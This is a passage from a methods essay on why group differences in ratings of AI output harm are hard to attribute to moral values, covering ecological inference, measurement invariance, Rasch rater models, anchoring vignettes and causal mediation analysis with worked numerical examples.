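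The statistician David Freedman and three colleagues had criticised King's method much earlier. In *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1998), they tested it on data for which they knew the true answers, and reported that its estimates were far off and its diagnostics, which are supposed to warn of failure, were unreliable. The neighbourhood model did better, although its inventors had proposed it mainly to show how much depends on the choice of assumption. In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), King granted that the critics had raised interesting issues but accused them of misrepresentation. The critics answered in *Rejoinder to King* that the method works on some datasets and fails on others, and that its diagnostics don't show which. The North Carolina result supports the critics on the main point, though King's estimate got the direction of the gap right.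 King later took a more cautious approach. In *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* (2020), Jiang, King and colleagues allow for some contextual effects and calculate bounds instead of a single estimate.

Researchers can't check the key assumption with averages alone. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (McCartan and Kuriwaki, 2025) therefore recommends a routine sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong unmeasured confounding must be to overturn a result. In North Carolina, leaving out any one of the measured covariates would shift the estimated gap by less than 10 points, so an unmeasured variable of similar strength could not erase it. For the Wallace election, the estimated gap between White and other voters was about 10 points in the wrong direction, and leaving out the state variable alone could shift the estimate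 by nearly 100 points.

Elzayn and colleagues use a different assumption, which they call contextual reinforcement. It holds that local conditions amplify whatever difference already exists between individuals. They applied it to Covid-19 vaccination. If Republicans are more hesitant about vaccines, counties with many Republicans may also have policies and social norms that discourage everyone from getting vaccinated. County averages would then be enough to show which party has the higher vaccination rate. The estimates were 61 to 81 percent for Democrats and 33 to 56 percent for Republicans. Health records for about a million individuals supported the assumption in this case. It would be false in the three invented regions, where raters with higher care scores give higher ratings than others in their region, but regions with higher average care scores have lower average ratings. The method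 would infer that caring people are more lenient, which is wrong in every region.

Many studies of raters don't need these methods. Davani and colleagues, for example, recorded each rater's moral values and offensiveness ratings, so anyone with their data can estimate the slope within countries directly. The methods are useful mainly when a company publishes only averages, or when the ratings and the values come from different people.

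### When the relation between groups is the question

Sometimes researchers want to know about the relation between groups itself. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* notes that the characteristics of a group can affect the individuals in it. Suppose insulting the monarch is a crime in one country, and everyone there has learned to treat jokes about the royal family as dangerous. Royalists and republicans both rate such jokes one point higher than they otherwise would. Comparing the two groups within that country can't reveal the effect, because both groups' ratings rise equally. Researchers would need to compare the country with others, or with itself before the law existed.

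In such a case, the slope among individuals can be correct and still describe the difference between countries poorly. Inferring the relation between groups from the relation among individuals is called the individualistic fallacy, the reverse of the ecological fallacy. In the worked example, a researcher relying on the slope of +0.3 would expect region 3's average rating to be 0.3 points higher than region 1's, but it is 0.5 points lower.

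This error may be easier to overlook because data on individuals seem more trustworthy. Confounding can occur at either level, yet *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a widespread belief in epidemiology that associations among individuals are inherently closer to the causal truth. Results at the two levels can also agree. Idrovo (2011), in *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy*, discusses research on radioactive iodine and thyroid cancer in Ukraine, where studies of areas and of individuals reached consistent conclusions. Idrovo also cites the view that recognising the individualistic fallacy is as important as recognising the ecological one.

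Researchers with data on individuals in many countries can estimate both relations at once by including each rater's own score and the country's average score in the same model. They can then see whether the two coefficients differ, as the coefficients for care do in the three invented regions. The estimate for country averages is less reliable because it depends on the number of countries, while the estimate for individual scores draws on thousands of raters.

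### Why about 20 countries are not enough

A dataset with 4,000 raters in 20 countries has only 20 data points for a correlation between country averages. Recruiting more raters makes each point more precise but doesn't add any points. With 20 countries, a correlation has to be above about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the observed correlation is 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the true relation could be negligible or very strong. Looking only at significant results also exaggerates weak correlations. If the true correlation is 0.2, a positive estimate has to be more than twice that to be significant.

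Testing several values makes false positives more likely. If none of the six moral foundations in the MFQ-2 were related to ratings and the six tests were independent, the chance that at least one would appear significant would be 26 percent.

All these figures assume that the countries are independent of one another, which is rarely true. Neighbouring countries often share a language, a religion and much of their history. If five of the 20 countries have similar values and ratings because of a common past, they provide less evidence than five unrelated countries would.

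A single unusual country can also determine the result. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which half the members of a group supported a candidate, and a simple regression on the precinct totals estimated their support at 51 percent. They then added one precinct where the group made up 90 percent of the population and supported the candidate unanimously. True support across all 21 precincts was 53 percent, but the regression estimate was off by more than 40 points. Adjusting for a variable that set this precinct apart brought the estimate back to 51 percent. They could construct that variable in a simulation, but researchers comparing real countries would have to know which of the unusual country's many differences to adjust for, and the ratings can't show this when there is only one such country.

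Adjusting for more variables can also leave too little variation to estimate an effect. Kuriwaki and McCartan consider adjusting the Wallace results for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. This is a plausible confounder, but it predicts the share of Black residents so well that little variation in that share remains after the adjustment. Regressions on country averages have the same problem. Income, religion and political institutions may all influence both values and ratings, but if they account for most of the differences in values between 20 countries, adjusting for them leaves very little variation in values to compare with ratings.

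### The same term in research on prediction

Researchers who study AI training data often use "ecological fallacy" for a different problem. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) asked whether knowing a rater's demographic group helps a model predict that person's ratings. Using 111,780 ratings that 5,002 people in the United States gave to online comments, they trained models to predict whether each person would call a given comment toxic.

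The study compared three model designs. In the baseline, all raters share a language model that processes the comment, and each rater has a separate output layer that learns from that person's ratings. The second design adds a layer between the language model and the output layers for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, which all members of the group share. The third has the same extra layers but assigns raters to groups at random. This control shows whether any improvement comes from information about the groups or just from the larger model.

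The extra layers made no significant difference. On a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic comments, the three designs scored 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 for men, and 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 for women. The results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar, although the scores for small groups varied widely between runs.

The groups may still rate differently. People had rated about 22 comments each on average, and the models learned from roughly three-quarters of these. If women are stricter on average, a woman's own ratings already reflect some of that strictness. The experiment therefore tested whether group membership improves predictions once a model has learned from a person's own ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues make a similar point, and accept that group membership can be a useful starting point for predicting individual decisions.

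They use the term to talk about prediction, warning that even if White raters are on average more likely to label African-American English as toxic, this needn't be true of every White rater. Robinson's point was that the relation between two variables across areas may differ from the relation among individuals. An average for White raters calculated from individual ratings doesn't involve that problem, because the researcher already knows each person's race and ratings.

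A relation can be real among individuals and still be of little use for prediction. In Robinson's data, immigrants were more likely to be illiterate, but foreign birth accounted for only 0.118² = 1.4 percent of the variance in illiteracy. So if group layers fail to improve predictions, that is not evidence that a difference between groups is spurious or that a slope across countries has the wrong sign. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) also uses "ecological fallacy" in the sense of Orlikowski and colleagues when it cites a finding that differences between individuals often exceed those between demographic groups.

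In a later study, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual people's ratings. They used five datasets with a total of 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions for raters who also appeared in the training data, but adding an identification number for each rater improved them much more. The demographic traits were almost no help in predicting the ratings of people who did not appear in the training data.

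Among the familiar raters, the researchers found that including traits helped most for people whose combination of traits was unique in the test set, and didn't consistently help for people with common combinations. The model had apparently used rare combinations like identification numbers, so most of what it seemed to have learned about groups was about particular people. All the raters in these datasets were from the United States, and neither experiment included moral values among the traits.

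## Could groups differ in how they read the item or use the scale?

A researcher who has each rater's harm ratings and moral values can avoid the ecological fallacy, but still has to assume that the numbers mean the same thing to everyone. People with the same values may rate a response differently because they use the scale differently, or because they understand the response or the question differently.

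### How habits of answering create gaps

A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way, whatever the question. Some people agree with most statements, some favour the ends of the scale, and others stay near the middle.

Suppose two groups see the same harm in every item. The first group rates mild items 2 and severe ones 4, while the second rates them 1 and 5. If 80 percent of the items are severe, the first group averages 3.6 and the second 4.2. If 20 percent are severe, the averages are 2.4 and 1.8. The second group looks stricter in one dataset and more lenient in the other, although its members judge harm and use the scale the same way in both.

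One remedy is to subtract each rater's average from all their ratings. This removes the effect of a habit of choosing high numbers, but it also removes the effect of any sincere belief that AI outputs are generally more harmful than other people think. The invented rater B3, who chose 5 every time, would get a zero for every response.

Questionnaires about moral values have the same problem. Someone who agrees with most statements will score high on care, purity and every other value. If such people also favour high numbers when rating harm, their value scores and harm ratings will be correlated for a reason unrelated to values. This complicates any analysis that treats values as a mediator.

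### When are moral values comparable across countries?

Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. Let η be a person's real concern for purity. Apart from random error, their answer to one purity statement is

answer = ν + λη.

The loading, λ, is how much the answer rises with each additional point of concern. The intercept, ν, is the expected answer of a person whose concern is zero. Researchers test for invariance in steps, and each step allows a further kind of comparison.

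| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong to which trait | The general structure of the traits |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly a trait is related to other things, such as harm ratings |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

One of the six purity statements is about people who "use foul language like it is nothing". If swearing is much rarer in one country than in another, people there might answer 1.2 points higher than people in the other country who care equally about purity. Averaged over the six statements, this would raise the first country's purity score by 0.2 points. Without scalar invariance, a difference in average scores may therefore not reflect a difference in values.

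Slopes within countries are more robust than country averages. Adding 0.2 to everyone's purity score in a country changes the average but not the slope relating purity to harm ratings. Metric invariance is enough to compare that slope between countries.

Even scalar invariance doesn't completely rule out response styles. The usual test can detect a statement whose intercept differs between groups in a way the others don't. But if the loadings are equal and a habit of agreeing raises the answers to all six statements by the same amount, the result is indistinguishable from a stronger concern for purity.

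The short form of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire failed long before the scalar step. Psychologists gave its 20 items to students around the world in 2012 and analysed the results from 27 countries, which they split at random into three sets of nine. In every country in the first set, the five-foundation model estimated a correlation above 1, which is impossible, between at least two foundations. They then pooled the data from these nine countries and let each item relate to any foundation. Only 10 of the 20 items were most strongly related to the foundation they were supposed to measure.

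The model rebuilt from these results ran properly in six countries of the second set but in only two of the third. For those six countries, the comparative fit index, which should ideally be above 0.95, was 0.87 when the countries only had to share a structure, 0.82 with equal loadings and 0.62 with equal intercepts. Average scores on this form are therefore a poor basis for comparing countries. The short form, the fixed order of the items and the modest samples may have contributed to the failure, but two other questionnaires did better with the same participants.

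Atari and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire as the MFQ-2, so this verdict may not apply to the new version. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) cites an overall fit index of 0.979 for the MFQ-2's six foundations. It also reanalyses answers from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. Those answers supported the six foundations but only weakly supported the theory that the foundations form two broader groups, one about protecting individuals and the other about binding communities together. Researchers in Türkiye also found six foundations, while a study in the United States and Britain found that loyalty to one's country and loyalty to one's group were separate.

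These results are encouraging about structure, but good overall fit does not show that intercepts are equal. A model can fit well even if people with the same concern for purity answer differently in different countries. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* cites a review that found little evidence of measurement invariance for questionnaires about morality, and notes that researchers often compare averages without checking for it. Comparing average purity scores between regions requires a test of scalar invariance for the MFQ-2 in the countries concerned.

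Sang and Stanton (2021) applied the same steps to ratings of harmful content in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*. They asked 170 people to judge one hateful and one neutral post by responding to statements such as "This post encourages violence," and compared raters aged 18 to 33 with older ones. Requiring equal loadings or equal intercepts didn't significantly worsen the fit. The fit worsened significantly only under a stricter requirement, that random error be equally large in both groups.

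Unequal error means only that answers scatter more widely in one group, which doesn't by itself prevent comparing the groups' averages. It therefore doesn't support Sang and Stanton's conclusions that the ratings are not invariant and that older raters have different beliefs about violent content and groundless accusations. However, only 27 of the raters were in the older group, so the tests could easily have missed unequal loadings or intercepts.

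### Separating harsh comments from harsh raters

A high rating may come from a very hateful comment or from a rater who readily sees hate. The Rasch model can separate the two. A "faceted" version has a term for each thing that influences a rating.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied it to 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They recruited 11,143 people in the United States, who each answered ten questions about every comment they saw, including how disrespectful or insulting it was and whether it called for violence or genocide. The model predicts the choice between two neighbouring answers, k and the next lower one:

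log(probability of answer k / probability of answer k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

- θ is the hatefulness of the comment.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. It is higher for genocide than for disrespect, because fewer comments call for genocide.
- α is the severity of the rater.
- τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k from the one below it.

The word "severity" is confusing here because a rater with a high α has a high threshold and is less likely to call a comment hateful. If θ − δ − τₖ equals 1, a rater whose α is 0 has a 73 percent probability of choosing the higher of the two answers (odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1). For a rater whose α is 1, the probability is 50 percent.

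Subtracting log-odds separates the effects of comments and raters in the model. If two raters answer the same question about the same comment, their log-odds differ only by the difference in their severity, α. If one rater answers the same question about two comments, the rater's severity cancels, leaving the difference in the comments' θ.

This works only if shared comments connect all the raters, directly or through other raters. Suppose half the raters judge half the comments, and the other raters judge the rest. If we add 1 to θ for every comment in the second half and 1 to α for every rater who judged them, θ − α stays the same, so the model predicts the same ratings. The data can't show whether one half has worse comments or harsher judges. Kennedy and colleagues avoided this by giving each person 20 comments that overlapped with other people's, plus six from a common reference set.

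The estimates of severity had a reliability of 94 percent, which means that almost all the variation in estimated severity came from real differences between raters rather than imprecise estimation. It doesn't mean that raters agreed. The figure may be somewhat too high, because the model assumes that a rater's ten answers about a comment are independent once it has accounted for the comment, the questions and the rater's severity. But someone who mistakes an ironic comment for a sincere one will probably give several answers that are too high.

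Kennedy and colleagues point out that under this model raters need to be consistent individually but don't need to agree with one another. Two people with very different severities should give different answers.

### Habit or conviction?

The model can be used to measure a rater's severity but not to identify its cause. Suppose a rater perceives every comment as more hateful than other people do, by v, and also has a higher threshold for choosing each higher number, by h. The right side of the equation becomes (θ + v) − δ − h − τₖ, so α = h − v. Only this difference can be estimated from the ratings. A rater with v = 1 and h = 0 perceives more hate than others do, while a rater with v = 0 and h = −1 perceives the same hate as everyone else but habitually chooses higher numbers. Both have an α of −1, and collecting more ratings of this kind would not distinguish them.

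This matters to developers who use the adjusted scores, θ, as training labels. The adjustment removes individual raters' scoring habits, but it also removes any conviction that applies to all the comments. If most members of a group sincerely find online comments more hateful than others do, the adjusted scores will not reflect that difference.

A change in format alone can alter a rater's severity. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer the ten questions about 70 comments from the reference set, then repeated the test with the questions in reverse order. The reversal significantly raised the severity of four models, reducing their odds of choosing a more hateful answer by 24 to 46 percent. Reordering the questions is unlikely to have changed the models' values.

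All nine models were more likely than the median human rater to call comments hateful. They were especially likely to do so on the general question about hate speech, but mostly less likely than their overall severity would predict on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. After examining the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models take the questions about extreme content more literally than people do. If so, part of the models' apparent severity comes from reading the questions differently.

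They also found that raters can agree even when a scale works badly. The models agreed well about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But the thresholds between successive answers to that question were out of order, so at least one answer was never the most likely choice for any comment. People had similar trouble with the five answers to the genocide question, and Kennedy and colleagues merged those answers into two.

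When raters' strictness depends on the subject, it is harder to attribute to a general habit. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) used the same corpus to estimate how severely each of 4,276 raters judged comments about Black people and, separately, comments about White people. Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels any strictness that applies equally to both. For the median Black rater, the odds of a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when an equally hateful comment targeted White people. For the median White rater, the ratio was 0.97. Individuals varied widely within both groups, and liberals were clearly more sensitive than conservatives to comments about Black people.

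Groups can also differ on some ratings of a single comment and agree on others. Black raters found one racist and sexist insult more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than White raters did, but the two groups agreed on how violent it was. If Black raters had a habit of choosing higher numbers, they would probably have rated the comment as more violent too.

Some response styles could still contribute to the difference in ratios. For example, a preference for the ends of the scale doesn't cancel in the subtraction if the comments about one group are more extreme than those about the other. Even if the extra sensitivity is real, it may not come from a difference in values. Black raters might care more about insults to Black people, but they might also recognise more of them or know from experience what such comments can lead to.

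### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can also measure how people use a scale by asking everyone to rate the same short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. Gary King and colleagues developed this method for surveys in which people assess their own situation. In one of their examples, people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexico held competitive elections. Both groups also rated the same descriptions of people with more or less political influence. Relative to their ratings of those descriptions, the respondents in China had less say than those in Mexico.

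We could do the same for harm. In this invented example, two raters judge three fixed responses, the anchors, and then a new one.

| Rater | Mild anchor | Moderate anchor | Severe anchor | New response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Relative to the anchors, P judges the new response more harshly than Q does, although Q looks stricter in the last column. P places the response between the moderate and severe anchors, while Q places it level with the moderate one.

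The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that each rater uses the scale the same way for the anchors and the new response. This assumption would fail if Q rated the anchors carefully and then rushed through the remaining items. Vignette equivalence means that all raters perceive the same amount of harm in an anchor and differ only in the number they give it.

Vignette equivalence is hard to assume about harm. If Q sincerely believes that the moderate anchor is worse than P thinks it is, the correction removes a difference in values as if it were a habit of using the scale. A joke about religion would be a bad anchor for comparing religious and secular raters. A description of concrete damage, such as a burn that heals within a week, would be better, though groups may disagree even about how bad that is. Anchors can therefore help show that a group is stricter about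 one kind of output than about others, but not that it has stricter values in general.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li and colleagues used a simpler form of anchoring by telling raters which prompts stood for 0 and 100. This fixes the ends of the scale, but raters who accept both examples may still disagree about how harmful a prompt must be to score 50.

### Judging the same words differently

Some disagreements arise before raters choose a number. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people compared the same pairs of model responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone saw at most a slight difference.

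The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the apparent reasons for disagreement into ten categories. A pair could belong to several categories. The table shows six of them. The other four concern whether a model should have refused a request, for reasons of safety or ability, and how it should have worded a refusal.

| Apparent reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
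| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues group length, format, taste and technical level under "response style", meaning the style of the model's response rather than a rater's habit. One example of an unclear task is the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which refers to a type of database software. One response described the software in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. Raters who prefer different responses here probably understood the request differently, and they need not hold different moral values.

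Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences instead of mistakes. But they inferred the reasons from the text without asking the raters. If one response is much longer than the other, for example, they could attribute the disagreement to length when the raters were divided over something else. Three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages also describe disagreements between individuals. A particular reading or preference could explain a gap between groups only if it were more common in one of them.

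Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, looked for a group difference of this kind in the hate speech corpus. They represented each comment aimed at people of colour as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then tested whether the same kinds of meaning went with high hate speech scores for White raters and for raters of colour. The patterns were mostly the same, and the difference between them explained only 1.9 percent of the variation that remained after accounting for the shared pattern and the average gap between the groups. Words about attacks and disease mattered more for White raters, while material that depends on context, including Spanish-language disputes within a community, mattered more for raters of colour.

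This is weak evidence about how the groups read comments. The themes changed when Ostrowicki and Plisiecki represented the text another way. They also appear to have used the corpus's continuous hate speech score as their outcome. Kennedy and colleagues' model gives each comment a single score, already adjusted for the raters' severity, so the score is poorly suited to detecting differences between people who rated the same comment.

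### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Disagreement can be systematic even among people whom most datasets would put in the same group. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified, US-trained psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They used eight scales from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), which they had discussed and practised using together in a 90-minute session. Only about 27 percent of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the responses.

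The raters disagreed most about "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", the scale for how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system and recommends professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Rater A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of these a 2. In an interview afterwards, C explained that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

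A dataset that recorded only profession and country would put all three raters in the same group, and their disagreement would look like noise within it. Jafari and colleagues did not report the raters' race, gender or age, but with only one person for each point of view, those labels could not have shown whether the disagreement followed demographic lines. The interviews were more informative, although people may partly reconstruct the reasons for their ratings after the fact.

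Krippendorff's alpha for the boundaries scale was −0.20, which is worse than chance. A difference in severity alone can make alpha negative. If one rater gave every response a 4, another a 3 and a third a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, although the raters would never contradict one another about which response was better. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as meaning that when one rater scored a response high, the others systematically scored it low. But C gave nearly everything a 2, so C's ratings could hardly move in the opposite direction to A's.

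C was not severe on every scale. C's averages on the two scales for potential harm were the highest of the three, at 4.73 and 4.78. The rubric in the paper's appendix defines a 5 on these scales as no foreseeable harm, although the paper treats high scores as a sign that C saw more danger in the responses. If the raters followed the rubric, C considered the responses safer than the others did and was strict mainly about disclaimers and empathy. The basic Rasch model would hide this pattern because it gives each rater a single severity.

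Jafari and colleagues interpret the dispute over boundaries as a conflict of values about the proper role of AI, which better measurement can't resolve. The rubric's wording suggests this is only partly true. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". A response with no disclaimer that refers the user to a doctor matches half of each description. C could reasonably give it a 2 and A a 4 even if they disagree only about which half counts.

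Splitting the scale into separate questions would help settle whether the groups read the item or use the scale differently. Raters could first record whether the AI system identifies itself as an AI and recommends professional help, and then judge whether it should have done so. If A and C agreed on the first two questions and still disagreed on the last, the remaining difference would be about what an AI system ought to do.

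## What must be true before values can be said to cause the difference?

Suppose raters in group B score half a point higher on concern for care than raters in group A, and their harm ratings are 0.3 points higher on average. Suppose also that the questionnaire works equally well in both groups, that everyone reads the items and uses the scale the same way, and that within each group, people with higher care scores give higher harm ratings. All of this could be true even if caring more has no effect on anyone's ratings.

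Mediation analysis is the usual method for testing whether values explain such a gap. It estimates how much of a cause's effect runs through a mediator, in this case values. The estimate has a causal meaning only under assumptions that the ratings can't confirm.

### The three regressions

The most popular version comes from Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*. Let G be 0 for raters in group A and 1 for raters in group B, let M be a rater's care score, and let Y be their harm rating. The researcher fits three equations:

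M = i₁ + aG + error

Y = i₂ + cG + error

Y = i₃ + c′G + bM + error

Here a is the difference in care scores between the groups, and c is the total gap in their ratings. In the third equation, b is how much ratings rise with each additional point of care among members of the same group, and c′ is the gap in ratings between members of different groups who have the same care score.

Baron and Kenny require a, b and c to be statistically significant, and c′ to be smaller than c. They consider the evidence strongest when c′ is zero. The product ab estimates the mediated part, and it equals c − c′ when the researcher fits all three equations by least squares to the same raters. To test this estimate, the researcher divides ab by its standard error, approximately √(b²sₐ² + a²s_b²), where sₐ and s_b are the standard errors of a and b.

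The effect c does not need to be significant, as Imai, Keele and Yamamoto showed in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010). If concern for care raised group B's ratings by 0.3 points and greater familiarity with crude humour lowered them by 0.3, there would be no gap between the groups, but values would still affect the ratings.

A more serious problem is that Baron and Kenny list only two assumptions: that the researcher measures the mediator without error, and that the outcome does not cause the mediator. They do not mention variables that influence both the mediator and the outcome. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, notes that Kenny had recognised the importance of such variables in a 1981 paper with Charles Judd. Pearl writes that most researchers in psychology and the social sciences ignored them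 because Baron and Kenny's article left them out. Zhang and Ding (2022), in *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, report that the approach had more than 100,000 citations.

### What the regressions are supposed to estimate

The coefficients describe a dataset, so we need the notation for potential ratings again to say what effect they estimate. M(g) is the care score a person would have as a member of group g, and Y(g, m) is the rating they would give as a member of group g with care score m. Whether it makes sense to imagine the same person in another group is a separate problem.

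Y(1, M(1)) is then a person's rating as a member of group B, with the values that membership would give them. Y(1, M(0)) is their rating as a member of group B who has kept the values they would have had in group A. The indirect effect changes the values and leaves everything else about membership alone:

δ(g) = Y(g, M(1)) − Y(g, M(0)).

The direct effect changes membership and leaves the values alone:

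ζ(g) = Y(1, M(g)) − Y(0, M(g)).

The total effect is δ(1) + ζ(0), which also equals δ(0) + ζ(1). The average of δ(g) over all raters is the average causal mediation effect (ACME).

Pearl uses an example about hiring to show why these effects are worth separating. A policymaker who wants to reduce the difference between men's and women's chances of being hired could hide applicants' gender from employers or work to equalise education. Hiding gender addresses its direct effect, while equalising education addresses the effect that runs through qualifications. Similarly, if a gap in harm ratings ran entirely through values, clearer instructions to raters would be unlikely to close it.

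Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)), the rating a member of group B would give with the values they would have had in the other group. Imai and colleagues mention that some statisticians are uncomfortable drawing any conclusions about such quantities. Estimating it requires using other people's ratings in place of the missing ones, and therefore an assumption about which people are comparable.

### Sequential ignorability

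The assumption that Imai and colleagues use is called sequential ignorability. Let X be the things the researcher has measured about each rater that group membership did not influence. For both values of g and g′, and for every m and x, the assumption requires

{Y(g′, m), M(g)} ⊥ G | X = x

and

Y(g′, m) ⊥ M(g) | G = g, X = x,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "among people with".

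The upper line rules out unmeasured confounding of group membership. Among people with the same X, the two groups must not differ systematically in the values or ratings their members would have had in either group. The lower line rules out unmeasured confounding of values. Among members of the same group with the same X, people who care a lot and people who care little must not differ in the ratings they would give at any fixed level of care.

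The researcher also needs positivity, which means that every relevant combination must be possible:

0 < P(G = g | X = x) and 0 < p(M(g) = m | G = g, X = x).

If all raters in group A scored below 3 on care and all raters in group B scored above 4, the data would contain no member of group A with group B's values. A regression would still produce an estimate by extending a straight line into a range with no data.

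Under these conditions, the ACME depends only on things the researcher can observe. For a mediator with separate levels, the identification formula of Imai and colleagues is

ACME(g) = Σₓ Σₘ E[Y | M = m, G = g, X = x] × {P(M = m | G = 1, X = x) − P(M = m | G = 0, X = x)} × P(X = x).

In words, this is how much the overall average rating would change if the mix of care levels shifted from group A's to group B's, while the average rating at each level stayed as it is in one group. This invented example has two levels of care and no X.

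| | Share with high care | Average rating, low care | Average rating, high care | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Group B | 60% | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

Using group A's ratings, the indirect effect is (3.0 − 2.0) × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.30, or half of the 0.6-point gap. Using group B's, it is (3.5 − 2.0) × 0.3 = 0.45, or three-quarters. Both answers are correct, and they differ because care affects ratings more in group B. The basic three regressions miss this difference because they fit one slope to both groups. Under sequential ignorability, their product ab equals the ACME only if the equations are linear and the indirect effect is the same in both groups. Adding a G × M term to the third equation removes the requirement that the effect be the same in both groups.

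### Why randomising the first variable is not enough

A 1997 experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, which Imai and colleagues reanalysed, shows which part of the assumption random assignment can guarantee. The researchers showed 136 students a television report about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. They randomly assigned 67 students to a version that presented the rally as a matter of free speech and 69 to one that presented it as a threat to public order. The students then answered questions about their tolerance of the Klan's speeches and rallies. The researchers also measured the proposed mediator, which was how important the students considered public order.

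The public order version raised the importance of public order by 0.67 points and lowered tolerance by 0.54 points, although the drop in tolerance was not significant in the reanalysis. Assuming sequential ignorability, the estimated indirect effect was −0.51 (95 percent confidence interval −0.97 to −0.05). This suggests that nearly all of the effect on tolerance ran through concern for public order.

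Students were randomly assigned to reports, which ruled out confounding of the first variable but not of the mediator, how much each student cared about public order. Conservative students may have cared more about public order than liberal students who saw the same report, and may also have differed from them in their tolerance of the Klan. Political ideology would then confound the relationship between the mediator and the outcome within each half of the experiment.

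Randomising the mediator as well would still leave an assumption that can't be tested directly. *Balancing Weights for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025) lists this assumption, cross-world independence, separately from the absence of confounding. It concerns a person's potential outcome under one treatment and that person's potential mediator under the other. No experiment can check it directly, because nobody can go through both treatments from the same starting point.

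### A mediated effect that does not exist

In the following invented example, membership is unrelated to the confounder, as if a coin had decided it, and the analysis still gives the wrong answer. Let U be how much abuse a rater has received online. Suppose that abuse makes people agree more strongly with statements about care and also makes them rate AI outputs as more harmful:

M = 0.5G + U + e

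Y = 0.3G + 0.4U + error

U and e each have a variance of 1, and both are independent of G and of each other. The error in the second equation is independent of everything else. M does not appear in that equation, so changing a rater's values would not change their rating. The true indirect effect is zero, and the whole gap of 0.3 is direct.

A researcher who has not measured U will get a different result. Within each group, the covariance of M and Y is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the variance of M is 1 + 1 = 2. The regression gives M a slope of b = 0.4/2 = 0.2. Since a = 0.5, the product ab is 0.1, and the direct effect appears to be 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The researcher would report that care mediates a third of the gap.

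Significance tests do not detect this bias. If the error in Y has a variance of 0.84 and the study has 500 raters in each group, the estimate of ab will typically be almost five standard errors from zero, and the results will usually meet all of Baron and Kenny's conditions. With ten times as many raters, the estimate would be about 15 standard errors from zero, because a larger sample increases precision but does not remove the bias.

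The error comes from comparing raters with equal care scores. Membership of group B adds 0.5 to a person's score, so if a member of group B has the same score as a member of group A, their U + e must be 0.5 lower. On average, half of this difference is in U, so the comparison matches members of group B with members of group A who have received 0.25 more abuse. This shrinks the gap in ratings by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The care score is a collider, since group membership and abuse both influence it.

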